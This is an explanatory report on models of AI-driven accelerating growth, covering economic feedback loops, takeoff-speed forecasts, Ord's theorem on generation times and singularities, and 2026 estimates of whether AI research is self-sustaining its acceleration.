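Some evidence suggests that coordination tools can increase the largest useful team size. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising agents that write fast code for AI chips. Agents that shared results and had specialised roles produced code that ran in 2% to 28% less time than code from independent agents, and agents that shared results without roles did worse than those with roles. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), coordination used less than 1% of the tokens, compared with 8% to 11% in a rival design. These are improvements at a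 given team size, but telling Trammell's three cases apart would require measuring how the largest useful team grows from one generation of AI to the next.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the largest team on record, a group of about ten thousand agents that OpenAI used to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents could message one another, but OpenAI's researchers still did part of the coordinating by choosing which version of the problem each group received, moving agents between problems and passing insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is unclear how much the additional agents helped.

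## Feedback through chips, industry and the wider economy

A shortage of chips limits AI research permanently only if nobody makes more chips or better ones. Models of a software intelligence explosion hold hardware fixed, which leaves out two other feedback loops. AI systems can do the research that improves chips, and the improved chips can run more AI systems. AI can also earn money, which pays for more chips and more research. This economic loop resembles Kremer's population model, with chips in place of people.

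### Tasks that machines cannot do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) worked out how much automation it would take to make economic growth explode. In their model, a fixed number of people do some of the tasks in making goods and in research, and machines do the rest. Better technology raises output, society invests part of that output in more machines, and some of those machines improve technology further.

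Growth becomes hyperbolic if each trip round this loop turns an improvement in technology into a larger one. Suppose machines do half the tasks in both production and research, output rises in proportion to technology, and a fixed research effort has a growth exponent of 1/2. Technology that is 1% better then eventually supports 2% more machines, because the extra output pays for machines that produce still more output. In turn, 1% more machines eventually support 1% better technology. One trip therefore turns a 1% improvement into 2%, and growth reaches a singularity even though people still do half of all tasks. If ideas became harder to find three times as steeply, a trip would return only 0.67%, and growth would not explode.

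These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so plentiful machine work can always make up for scarce human work. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the more natural case. If the elasticity were above 1, human work would not be essential, and ordinary investment in machines could cause an explosion without further automation.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the tasks that only people can do limit total output. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machines do 90% of tasks in unlimited quantities, and everyone moves to the remaining 10%. Output then levels off at 100 times what people would produce alone. Further growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers have become about a hundred billion times as fast since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

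This ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks. At 99% automation, it would be 10,000 times the original output. But if machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the ceiling rises only exponentially, so growth can stay hyperbolic only while automation keeps speeding up. Even full automation might leave bottlenecks, because physics limits how efficient a power plant can be, however well it is designed.

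### Davidson's 2023 forecast

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, combines software, hardware and investment in one model. It starts from the amount of computing that would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. That amount is very uncertain, but far larger than any training run of the time. As effective compute rises towards it, AI can do more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. The added investment, better chips and better algorithms raise effective compute further.

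The report estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gives its forecast as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The three years begin when AI could readily do the first 20% of tasks, which may be well before businesses use it for them.

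The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3 times a year, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 column. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which has the same effect as roughly tripling the number of chips each year. If the largest training runs use a constant share of the stock, their effective compute rises about tenfold a year.

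At that rate, AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute in four years with no further acceleration. If the gap were that size, a takeoff of about three years would need only a modest boost from feedback. Investment would also need to keep growing at its recent pace, which in the long run depends on how much AI earns.

### Weak loops that add up

The same four economists model innovation as a network of research fields in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, so feedback loops that are too weak to cause an explosion alone can cause one together.

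As a simplified example, suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chip design, and the returns to research, r, are 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips. The number of chips stays fixed, but better designs replace old ones immediately. Doubling either the software's efficiency or the power of each chip doubles the number of AI researchers.

Neither loop alone would make progress accelerate, because each has an r below 1. If both software and chips improve, each doubling of cumulative research produces 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 doublings of the AI workforce, so the next doubling of research takes less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling of cumulative research takes one year.

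| Research that AI does | Doublings of the AI workforce per doubling of research | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software research | 0.7 | 1.23 | infinite |
| All chip research | 0.6 | 1.32 | infinite |
| All software research and half of chip research | 1.0 | 1 | infinite |
| All of both | 1.3 | 0.81 | 5.3 years |

The third row assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between human and AI work. With that elasticity, chips contribute half as much when AI does only half the tasks, and growth eventually becomes exponential.

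Adding the returns works here because one AI workforce serves both fields equally. In a larger network, some links are stronger than others, so the general condition uses a matrix. Each row shows how much one technology eventually improves when another gets 1% better:

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in software | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Gain in chips | 0.6% | 0.6% |

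Suppose software improves by 7% and chips by 6%. The AI workforce grows by about 13%, which then improves software by a further 9.1% and chips by a further 7.8%. Both gains are 1.3 times as large as before. This 1.3 is the dominant eigenvalue of the feedback matrix, the factor by which improvements multiply on each pass through the network once they have settled into fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that this eigenvalue is above 1.

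Two fields that are each too weak alone will together produce explosive growth if the product of the links between them is larger than the product of the amounts by which each field's own loop falls short of 1. Here the links multiply to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the shortfalls to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so growth explodes. Even two fields that cannot improve themselves at all could cause an explosion by improving each other, if the product of their links were above 1.

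### How much automation is enough?

The full model of Davidson and colleagues adds the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computing. They found that three kinds of data are enough to tell whether growth explodes: labour's share of income, how steeply returns diminish in each field, and how much of each sector's work AI does. They took their estimates of returns from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of language models.

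Davidson and colleagues report that the threshold would be only 13% if AI took over the same share of tasks everywhere. Automating a task in hardware research would contribute about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in producing final goods, because returns have diminished much less steeply in hardware than in other fields. Automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

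Going from 8% to 13% has such a large effect because the gains compound. If each pass through the feedback loop returns half of the previous improvement, the total gain is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or twice the original improvement. If each pass returns nine-tenths, the total is ten times the original. The total becomes infinite if each pass returns the whole improvement.

The history of automation is a reason to doubt the 13% threshold. Machines have surely taken over more than 13% of the tasks people did in 1800, yet growth has not exploded. The calculation combines human and machine tasks in the same way as a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Aghion and colleagues point out that in Zeira's model, growth rates and capital's share of income rise as automation proceeds, whereas both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. People may have kept inventing new tasks as fast as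 machines took over old ones, or earlier machines may have done little of the research, where automation matters most. Either could explain why there was no explosion, but the historical record still counts against such a low threshold.

### A singularity within six years

In the best-known simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. The singularity comes this soon largely because they calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress.

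Software efficiency that triples every year has a continuous growth rate of about 110%. At that rate, a single growth equation with a p of 1.15 reaches a singularity in about six years. An economy growing at 3% a year with the same p would take more than 200 years. Davidson and colleagues also warn that explosive growth can take many decades to become dramatic if the loops are only slightly above the threshold.

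The six-year figure, like the 13%, leaves out bottlenecks by assuming that growing numbers of AI workers can make up for tasks that only people can do. If they can't, each increase in the AI workforce adds less to output than the last, and growth slows. The column calls this "endogenous dampening" and cites a 2026 paper on it by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

Davidson and colleagues also analysed growth with such bottlenecks and found that it can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This answers the objection, because better AI should be able to do more tasks. But it assumes fast automation instead of an absence of serious bottlenecks, and that assumption is demanding if automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year is not enough, as in the 2017 model. The six-year estimate therefore applies to an economy without serious bottlenecks and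 is a poor forecast for the actual economy.

The economic loop also adds unknown quantities. In the version by Cunningham and colleagues, growth accelerates if three channels together exceed one. The first is the direct effect of AI on algorithms. The second runs from AI to economic output, then to more training compute and data, and back to AI. The third runs from output to more computing for experiments and for running AI researchers. Testing the condition requires five additional elasticities:

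- the effect of AI capability on economic output
- the effect of training compute on capability
- the effect of data on capability
- the effect of computing for experiments on algorithmic progress
- the effect of computing for running AI systems on algorithmic progress

If the first of these is zero, AI earns nothing extra, so the economic loop disappears and the other four do not affect whether growth accelerates.

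### Three loops compared

Tom Davidson had earlier worked with Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill at Forethought on the chances that each loop would produce accelerating progress. Their 2025 note, which they describe as rough, assumes that AI has already automated the relevant work.

| Loop | Estimated returns, r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
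| Software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The estimate of r for chip technology starts at about 5 for all the resources that go into hardware research. Thinking might account for 60% of those resources, which reduces r to 3. More powerful chips also allow a company to train more capable AI, which roughly doubles r to 6. The estimate then drops to 4 because researchers have already found the easier improvements, and drops further, by an unspecified amount, because many experts think current chip technology is nearing its physical limits. If those limits are close enough, they would matter more than all the other adjustments.

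The chip production loop needs robots that can build chip factories and more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many things, which by itself gives an r of 1. Any improvement the robots make to their own design raises r. Scarce raw materials would lower it, though in the past new extraction methods have more than made up for scarcity.

In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek also find that machines that can produce more machines dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research alone may not. But faster growth need not be hyperbolic. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines made all goods while technology improved at a steady rate, the growth rate would itself rise exponentially. The result would resemble Moravec's double exponential, which never reaches infinity. Automating research as well could produce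 a singularity, if ideas did not become harder to find too quickly.

The combined chances in the table are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the loops to fail for related reasons. For example, if extra intelligence turns out to help little with research, all three loops would be weaker. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 82.5% for the first two and 96.5% for all three, even without counting cases where loops too weak to accelerate alone do so together.

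Chip production is the most likely of the three loops to accelerate, but it depends on building factories, so it could speed up for years and still be slower than software. The probabilities cover only what is technologically possible. They leave out regulation, cultural resistance and deliberate decisions to slow down, which lower the overall chance of acceleration, according to the note.

### The pace of organisations

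In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects without being a separate species of intelligence.

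The main example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. If discovery took four years and trials eight, instant discovery would shorten the wait only from twelve years to eight. In the growth models, the trials are an essential task that AI has not automated.

The objection is strongest against the economic loop. AI raises output only when hospitals, banks and other businesses reorganise their work around it, and slow adoption leaves less income to spend on chips. Permits, power connections and construction also delay new chip factories. The objection is weaker against the software loop, because a few AI companies can reorganise their own research much faster than a whole economy can change.

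Kapoor and colleagues make a different argument about AI research itself. AI has improved rapidly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, but they see a widening gap between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is good evidence that those agents could not do open-ended research on their own. But it concerns ability, which can change with the next AI system, so it doesn't support the idea that organisations set the pace.

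The modellers can reply that their loops need less adoption than the objection suggests. In the six-year simulation, only 5% of tasks outside software are automated. Investors can also pay for chips before the income arrives, so computing can grow faster than adoption for a while. These replies are reasonable for the first few years of an explosion but weaker for later years, when investors would want returns and each further doubling of chips would require far more factories and power.

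Kapoor and colleagues accept that the bottlenecks could ease. They ask whether computer simulations could replace part of drug testing and how regulators might change their procedures. Each such reform would let AI take over another task that holds back growth. According to Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode despite bottlenecks only if AI takes over such tasks quickly. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast institutions will allow this, which can't be determined from the returns to research or the growth in computing.

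## How long each round of improvement takes

An AI system that is better at research has to be trained before it can do any. Most growth models leave out this delay, so in them every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone discovers it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford includes the delay and finds that superexponential growth remains possible but a finite-time singularity becomes much harder to reach.

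### Superexponential growth without a singularity

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves no room between exponential growth and a singularity, but other equations do. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = kA log A.

This is Moravec's double-exponential equation in different units. Suppose A starts at 2 and reaches 4 (2²) after one year. It then reaches 16 (2⁴) after two years, 256 (2⁸) after three and 65,536 (2¹⁶) after four, so the exponent doubles every year. After ten years A has 309 digits, but it is finite at every date.

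AI research could follow such an equation if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of that number, because each benefits slightly from the others' work. Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to a hyperbola because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks the case is plausible but narrow, since the result would change if researchers duplicated a little effort or if ideas got slightly harder to find.

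A simple test shows which equations lead to a singularity. Write f(A) for the speed of progress when capability is at level A. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

T = ∫ dA/f(A), summed from A₀ to ∞.

A goes to infinity at time T if this total is finite, and never does if it is infinite. The speed must also stay above zero, or A would stop rising. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) had already used this test in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* to separate runaway growth from growth that is merely very fast.

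The table shows the test's results for five equations, with k = 1 and A starting at about 2.72, so that log A starts at 1. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Speed of progress, dA/dt | Time for A to reach a billion | Time for A to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19.7 | infinite |
| A^1.1 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| A log A | 3.0 | infinite |
| A (log A)² | 0.95 | 1 |
| A² | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Growth at speed A log A has no singularity and growth at speed A^1.1 does, yet A log A reaches a billion in less than half the time. The A^1.1 curve eventually overtakes it, but only when both values have about 3,700 digits, which is beyond any range that could matter in practice.

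These curves would also be hard to tell apart by measurement. For A log A, the growth exponent at a given level is 1 + 1/log A, which stays above 1 but falls towards it as A grows. At A = 22,000 the exponent is 1.1, the same as for the hyperbola. Ord concludes that an exponent above or below 1 over some range is only limited evidence for or against a coming singularity, respectively, because faster growth at one level can make up for slower growth at another.

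This is a problem for Jafari and colleagues' proposal that AI companies estimate the exponent from records of computing, power use and benchmark scores, and treat the result as a safety test. A safe result today would not guarantee a safe result at ten times the capability. Their other proposal, to limit the speed of improvement directly with power caps and similar controls, does not depend on extrapolating the exponent.

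### Improvement in rounds

In practice, AI improves in rounds, each ending with a new system that can work on the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term already used in studying populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions. The delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor slowed the reaction by lengthening its average generation time.

Many feedback loops have rounds so short that a continuous equation describes them well enough. When a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, for example, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. But a round of AI development can last months, which makes a continuous equation much less accurate.

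Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 11 trillion in six rounds. This growth is doubly exponential, but A never reaches infinity. Under the matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity in the time of a single round, in which the stepwise version only doubles.

If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, there can be no singularity, however large the gains are. For example, if each round takes six months, only 20 rounds fit in ten years, and the sum of 20 finite gains is finite. The same is true for any other finite period, and for rounds of different lengths as long as they never get shorter than some minimum.

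A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

A grows past every level before a finite date if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains in A do not. If the lengths add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds.

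| Lengths of successive rounds, in months | Gains in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, … | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Exponential growth |
| 12, 6, 4, 3, … | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Superexponential growth, no singularity |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Singularity after 24 months |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | A total gain of 2 after 24 months |

If rounds shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round. In an extreme example from Ord, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. But A never becomes infinite in a finite time, because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity.

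Ord contrasts this with a case in which the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. These lengths have a finite sum, so A reaches a singularity after about 101 years. An hour before then, however, A has risen by only about 1,370. The 620-digit case is far more worrying for anyone concerned about dangerous AI, even though it has no singularity.

Ord takes the theorem to show that a singularity depends mainly on shortening the rounds. A growth curve can get steeper because each round adds more or takes less time, but it can become infinitely steep by a finite date only if the time per round falls to zero. Solomonoff's chip series meets this condition because faster chips shorten the next round. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real rounds can get arbitrarily short, so he regards superexponential growth without a singularity as the default outcome of strong feedback.

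The theorem is most useful for judging when a continuous model stops working, which is roughly when its doubling time falls to the length of a round. In the earlier software example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 87% as long as the last. The sixth doubling, about two years in, takes three months. If each new system still needs a three-month training run by then, the equation no longer describes progress well, and there is little reason to trust its prediction of a singularity two years later.

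### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

A company is more likely to know its doubling time than its generation time, but the doubling time depends on both how long a round lasts and how much it increases A. A one-month round that doubles A and a two-month round that quadruples it have the same doubling time. If rounds always last a month but bring ever larger gains, the doubling time falls towards zero, but a singularity remains impossible.

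Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Many readers of the economic models would take this for a hyperbola. But a growth rate that rises by ten percentage points every month gives, after t months, growth of about

e^(0.05t²).

Total growth is roughly 1,300-fold after one year and three trillion-fold after two. The doubling time falls to about two and a half weeks after one year and less than two days after ten, but never reaches zero.

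On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls by the same amount every month until it reaches zero. If growth is 10% one month and 20% the next, the doubling time falls from 6.9 months to 3.5, so a hyperbola would bring it to about zero in the third month. In Ord's example, it is 2.3 months in the third month and 1.7 in the fourth. Comparing how fast the doubling time falls from month to month is therefore more informative than noting only that it falls, though with noisy data even this comparison would require a long record.

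### Singularities that depend on the measure

Taking the logarithm of a capability measure, as with chess ratings, can turn a double exponential into an ordinary exponential, but it cannot remove a singularity. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can go to infinity without the other. Researchers can agree on whether a singularity lies ahead even if they disagree about which of two similar measures is the natural one.

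Other pairs of measures give different growth curves for the same AI. Suppose an AI fails at 10% of its tasks and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 after five months, to 100 after nine and to infinity after ten. Its success rate rises steadily from 90% to 100% over the same period. The infinity comes from the choice of measure and means only that the AI no longer fails at those tasks.

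Physicists call this a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of the coordinates. The infinite time horizons in the *AI 2027* model are similar artefacts. Effective compute could also be misleading, because it might rise without limit while AI remained poor at work that no automatic test can score.

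If rounds have a minimum length, a capability measure can reach infinity in finite time only if it is infinite at some finite level of ability. The number of tasks between failures is one such measure, because it is infinite for an AI that never fails. Measures like this seem unlikely to drive an explosion, since an AI that can work for longer without a mistake does not necessarily finish the next round sooner. Generation time, the length of each round, is measured in calendar time and so does not depend on the choice of capability scale.

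### From human speed to machine speed

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a limit on capability to sketch how an explosion might unfold. At first, human researchers improve AI at an exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches its limit.

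Suppose every round doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each takes 10% less time than the last. With no minimum length, the singularity comes after 120 months. If rounds can't take less than one month, they stop getting shorter after about 110 months, when A has already grown 17 million-fold. A then doubles nine more times by month 120, a further 500-fold gain, instead of doubling infinitely many times. The growth follows the hyperbola almost exactly for most of its course.

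The machine-speed phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability, A, by a constant factor. If each round adds a constant amount, capability grows linearly. If the gains shrink from round to round, it grows even more slowly.

An intelligence explosion could hit a ceiling at any of several levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems for long. Resources impose a tighter limit, since the solar system has only one star to supply energy. The limit may be tighter still if the best possible neural network on silicon chips falls far short of what physics allows, or if training data lacks the information that some skills need. An explosion might also stall early because the AI that began it has a weakness, or because each new system is larger and more complex than the last and so harder to improve.

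Ord's list gives reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion would end only in something close to perfect rationality, as people sometimes assume. It also suggests that two explosions with different starting points could end at different levels. In forecasts, the minimum generation time determines how fast the fastest phase is, and the ceiling determines how long that phase lasts.

### Feedback with a fixed delay

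A second model reaches a similar conclusion without dividing progress into rounds. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, keeps a continuous equation but makes research depend on how capable AI was some time ago:

dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ.

Capability x measures how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, on a logarithmic scale. The constant b is the pace of research without help from AI, and f(x) falls as further progress gets harder. Φ is the boost from AI, which depends on the value of x at an earlier time, t − τ. The delay τ is how long an improvement takes to speed up research.

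Burtsev uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to compare how much an improvement boosts research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes. If a small improvement makes research 3% more productive but further progress 2% harder, the number is 3/2. Improvements amplify from one cycle to the next when the number is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1. Only the part of the boost that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system counts, so slow or unreliable evaluation can bring the number below 1 even when the AI does excellent research.

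With no delay and constant percentages, this model reduces to the ordinary growth equation, and a reproduction number above 1 means the same as p above 1. A fixed delay leaves that threshold in place but removes the singularity. However much money and computing a company adds, an advantage can't grow at a continuous rate faster than

ln(reproduction number)/τ.

With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an advantage can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 every six months. This is a continuous growth rate of about 0.81 per year, so the advantage takes at least ten months to double. Because x is the logarithm of efficiency, exponential growth in x means double exponential growth in efficiency, which is the same superexponential growth without a singularity that Ord found.

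Burtsev ran four scenarios with a delay of six months. In all of them, AGI is halfway to the limit of what the current approach to AI can achieve, and superintelligence is four-fifths of the way there. Without feedback, AGI comes after 24 years, in 2050, a date chosen to fit expert surveys. Progress gets harder as AI nears the limit, so the reproduction number always ends up below 1.

| Scenario | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
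|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the smooth scaling scenario, feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years even though it is far too weak to amplify itself. In the rapid transition, superintelligence follows AGI by about five and a half months, so a six-month delay before improvements speed up research does not guarantee six months' warning. Improvements made after AGI have not yet sped up research by then, so the final jump depends entirely on feedback from weaker systems.

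Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback or how quickly the research gets harder, and Burtsev offers the scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. The slow starting point also matters, because 2050 is decades later than the AI Futures Model's dates. The distinction between speed and amplification is more reliable. Extra money or chips can make progress fast without making it self-amplifying, and a process that has only just become self-amplifying can look like ordinary progress for some time.

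Companies also learn from one another. In another of Burtsev's illustrations, three companies are each below the threshold, but share enough of their advances to be above it as a group. Their leader takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for the leader of a more secretive group, even though that group puts more effort into research and has a shorter delay.

### How short can a round get?

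AI research contains many feedback loops of very different lengths. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside them stays the same, so their speed is a poor guide to how fast AI as a whole can improve.

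Post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training run, can already be fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Cursor collects users' reactions to Composer's work, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it before release. The reported gains are small. Composer's edits stayed in users' code about 2% more often, and users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies.

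Composer's training cycle is short, but it is not yet recursive self-improvement, because Composer learns from users rather than from its own research. The cycle also shows how a minimum generation time can arise. Users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to come less often as tasks get longer. Better AI may therefore lengthen this cycle.

Main training runs have been getting longer. According to Epoch AI, the time that leading language models spend in training has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects this to stop at around nine months, because a company that waits can start with better algorithms and chips. A simple calculation reproduces the figure. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that must end on a fixed date achieves an amount of training proportional to

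L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year and the computing that a dollar buys has been rising 1.35-fold, so g is about 1.4 and L is 8.6 months.

The same formula suggests that the trend would reverse during an explosion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about a month. Companies would then have a strong reason to shorten their runs, even without a technical breakthrough in training speed. However, the formula can't give the minimum length of a useful run, and the run is only part of a round. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that a company first runs experiments, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases.

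Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. It assumes that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, training must also take half as long, which a company can achieve by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is much larger if one doubling would otherwise be enough, because retraining raises the number to two.

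The delay is longer if automation arrives before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought simulated an explosion that begins with software progress at about ten times its 2025 pace. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
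|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concludes that retraining would slow an explosion without preventing one. This holds only while training can keep getting faster. Seven halvings would reduce a three-month run to less than a day, and at some point the work may not be divisible among more chips. If training time stops falling, Ord's theorem rules out a singularity, but AI would already have improved a great deal by then. Some improvements, such as better tools or lower running costs, need no new training run, so the table may overstate the delay.

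Better data would narrow this disagreement. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and for post-training with reinforcement learning. A steady fall in these times would be an early sign of acceleration. If there is a lower limit, the times would stop falling while AI continued to improve.

### A constant tenfold speed-up

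Progress can be dangerously fast without any lasting acceleration. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast, and research speeds up no further. Capability that would have followed the path A(t) with human researchers now follows A(10t). The curve has the same shape, but each year brings a decade of progress at the human pace. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year at the human pace, it rises about 59,000-fold in one year at the faster pace.

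Institutions would still have to respond in ordinary calendar time. During a three-month safety review, AI would advance as much as it used to in two and a half years. A law that took two years to pass would regulate technology that was twenty years out of date by the old standard. Chan and colleagues give this compression of years into months as a reason for governments to prepare, even though the evidence for an explosion is preliminary.

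A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace, which Ord thinks would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Each new release could also improve much more on the last, giving society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before far more powerful ones replaced them.

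## Is AI progress sustaining its own acceleration in 2026?

AI companies hire more researchers and buy more chips every year, so their progress could speed up without help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They call such acceleration self-sustaining, and for algorithmic efficiency it means a growth exponent p above 1. In September 2026 they made a rough estimate of how close AI companies were to it.

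### A threshold of 15% per point

Their test multiplies three quantities:

- the returns to research, r
- the extra research effort that comes from AI one point more capable
- the extra points of capability that come from better algorithms

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. Points refer to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Research effort combines human staff, computing for experiments and computing for running AI researchers.

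Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they assumed that research effort has too, because company staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year.

The calibration uses 6.5 for the third quantity. AI systems score about 6.5 points higher when training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the calibration assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.

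They had almost no evidence for the second quantity, so they calculated how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means 15% more research effort for each point.

Each time efficiency doubles, AI gains 4.5 points. With an r of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so those 4.5 points must double research effort or the next doubling will take longer. Research effort doubles over 4.5 points if it grows by 15% per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

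### From a fourfold gain to 9%

To see how actual gains compare, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming tool Claude Code. No study at the time had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

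ln(4)/16 = 0.087,

or about 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a gain of almost twelvefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think that even 9% per point is too high for this period. The engineers estimated their own productivity, which people tend to overestimate. Staff are also only one input to research. If their share is a third and the elasticity of substitution between staff and the other inputs is 1, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

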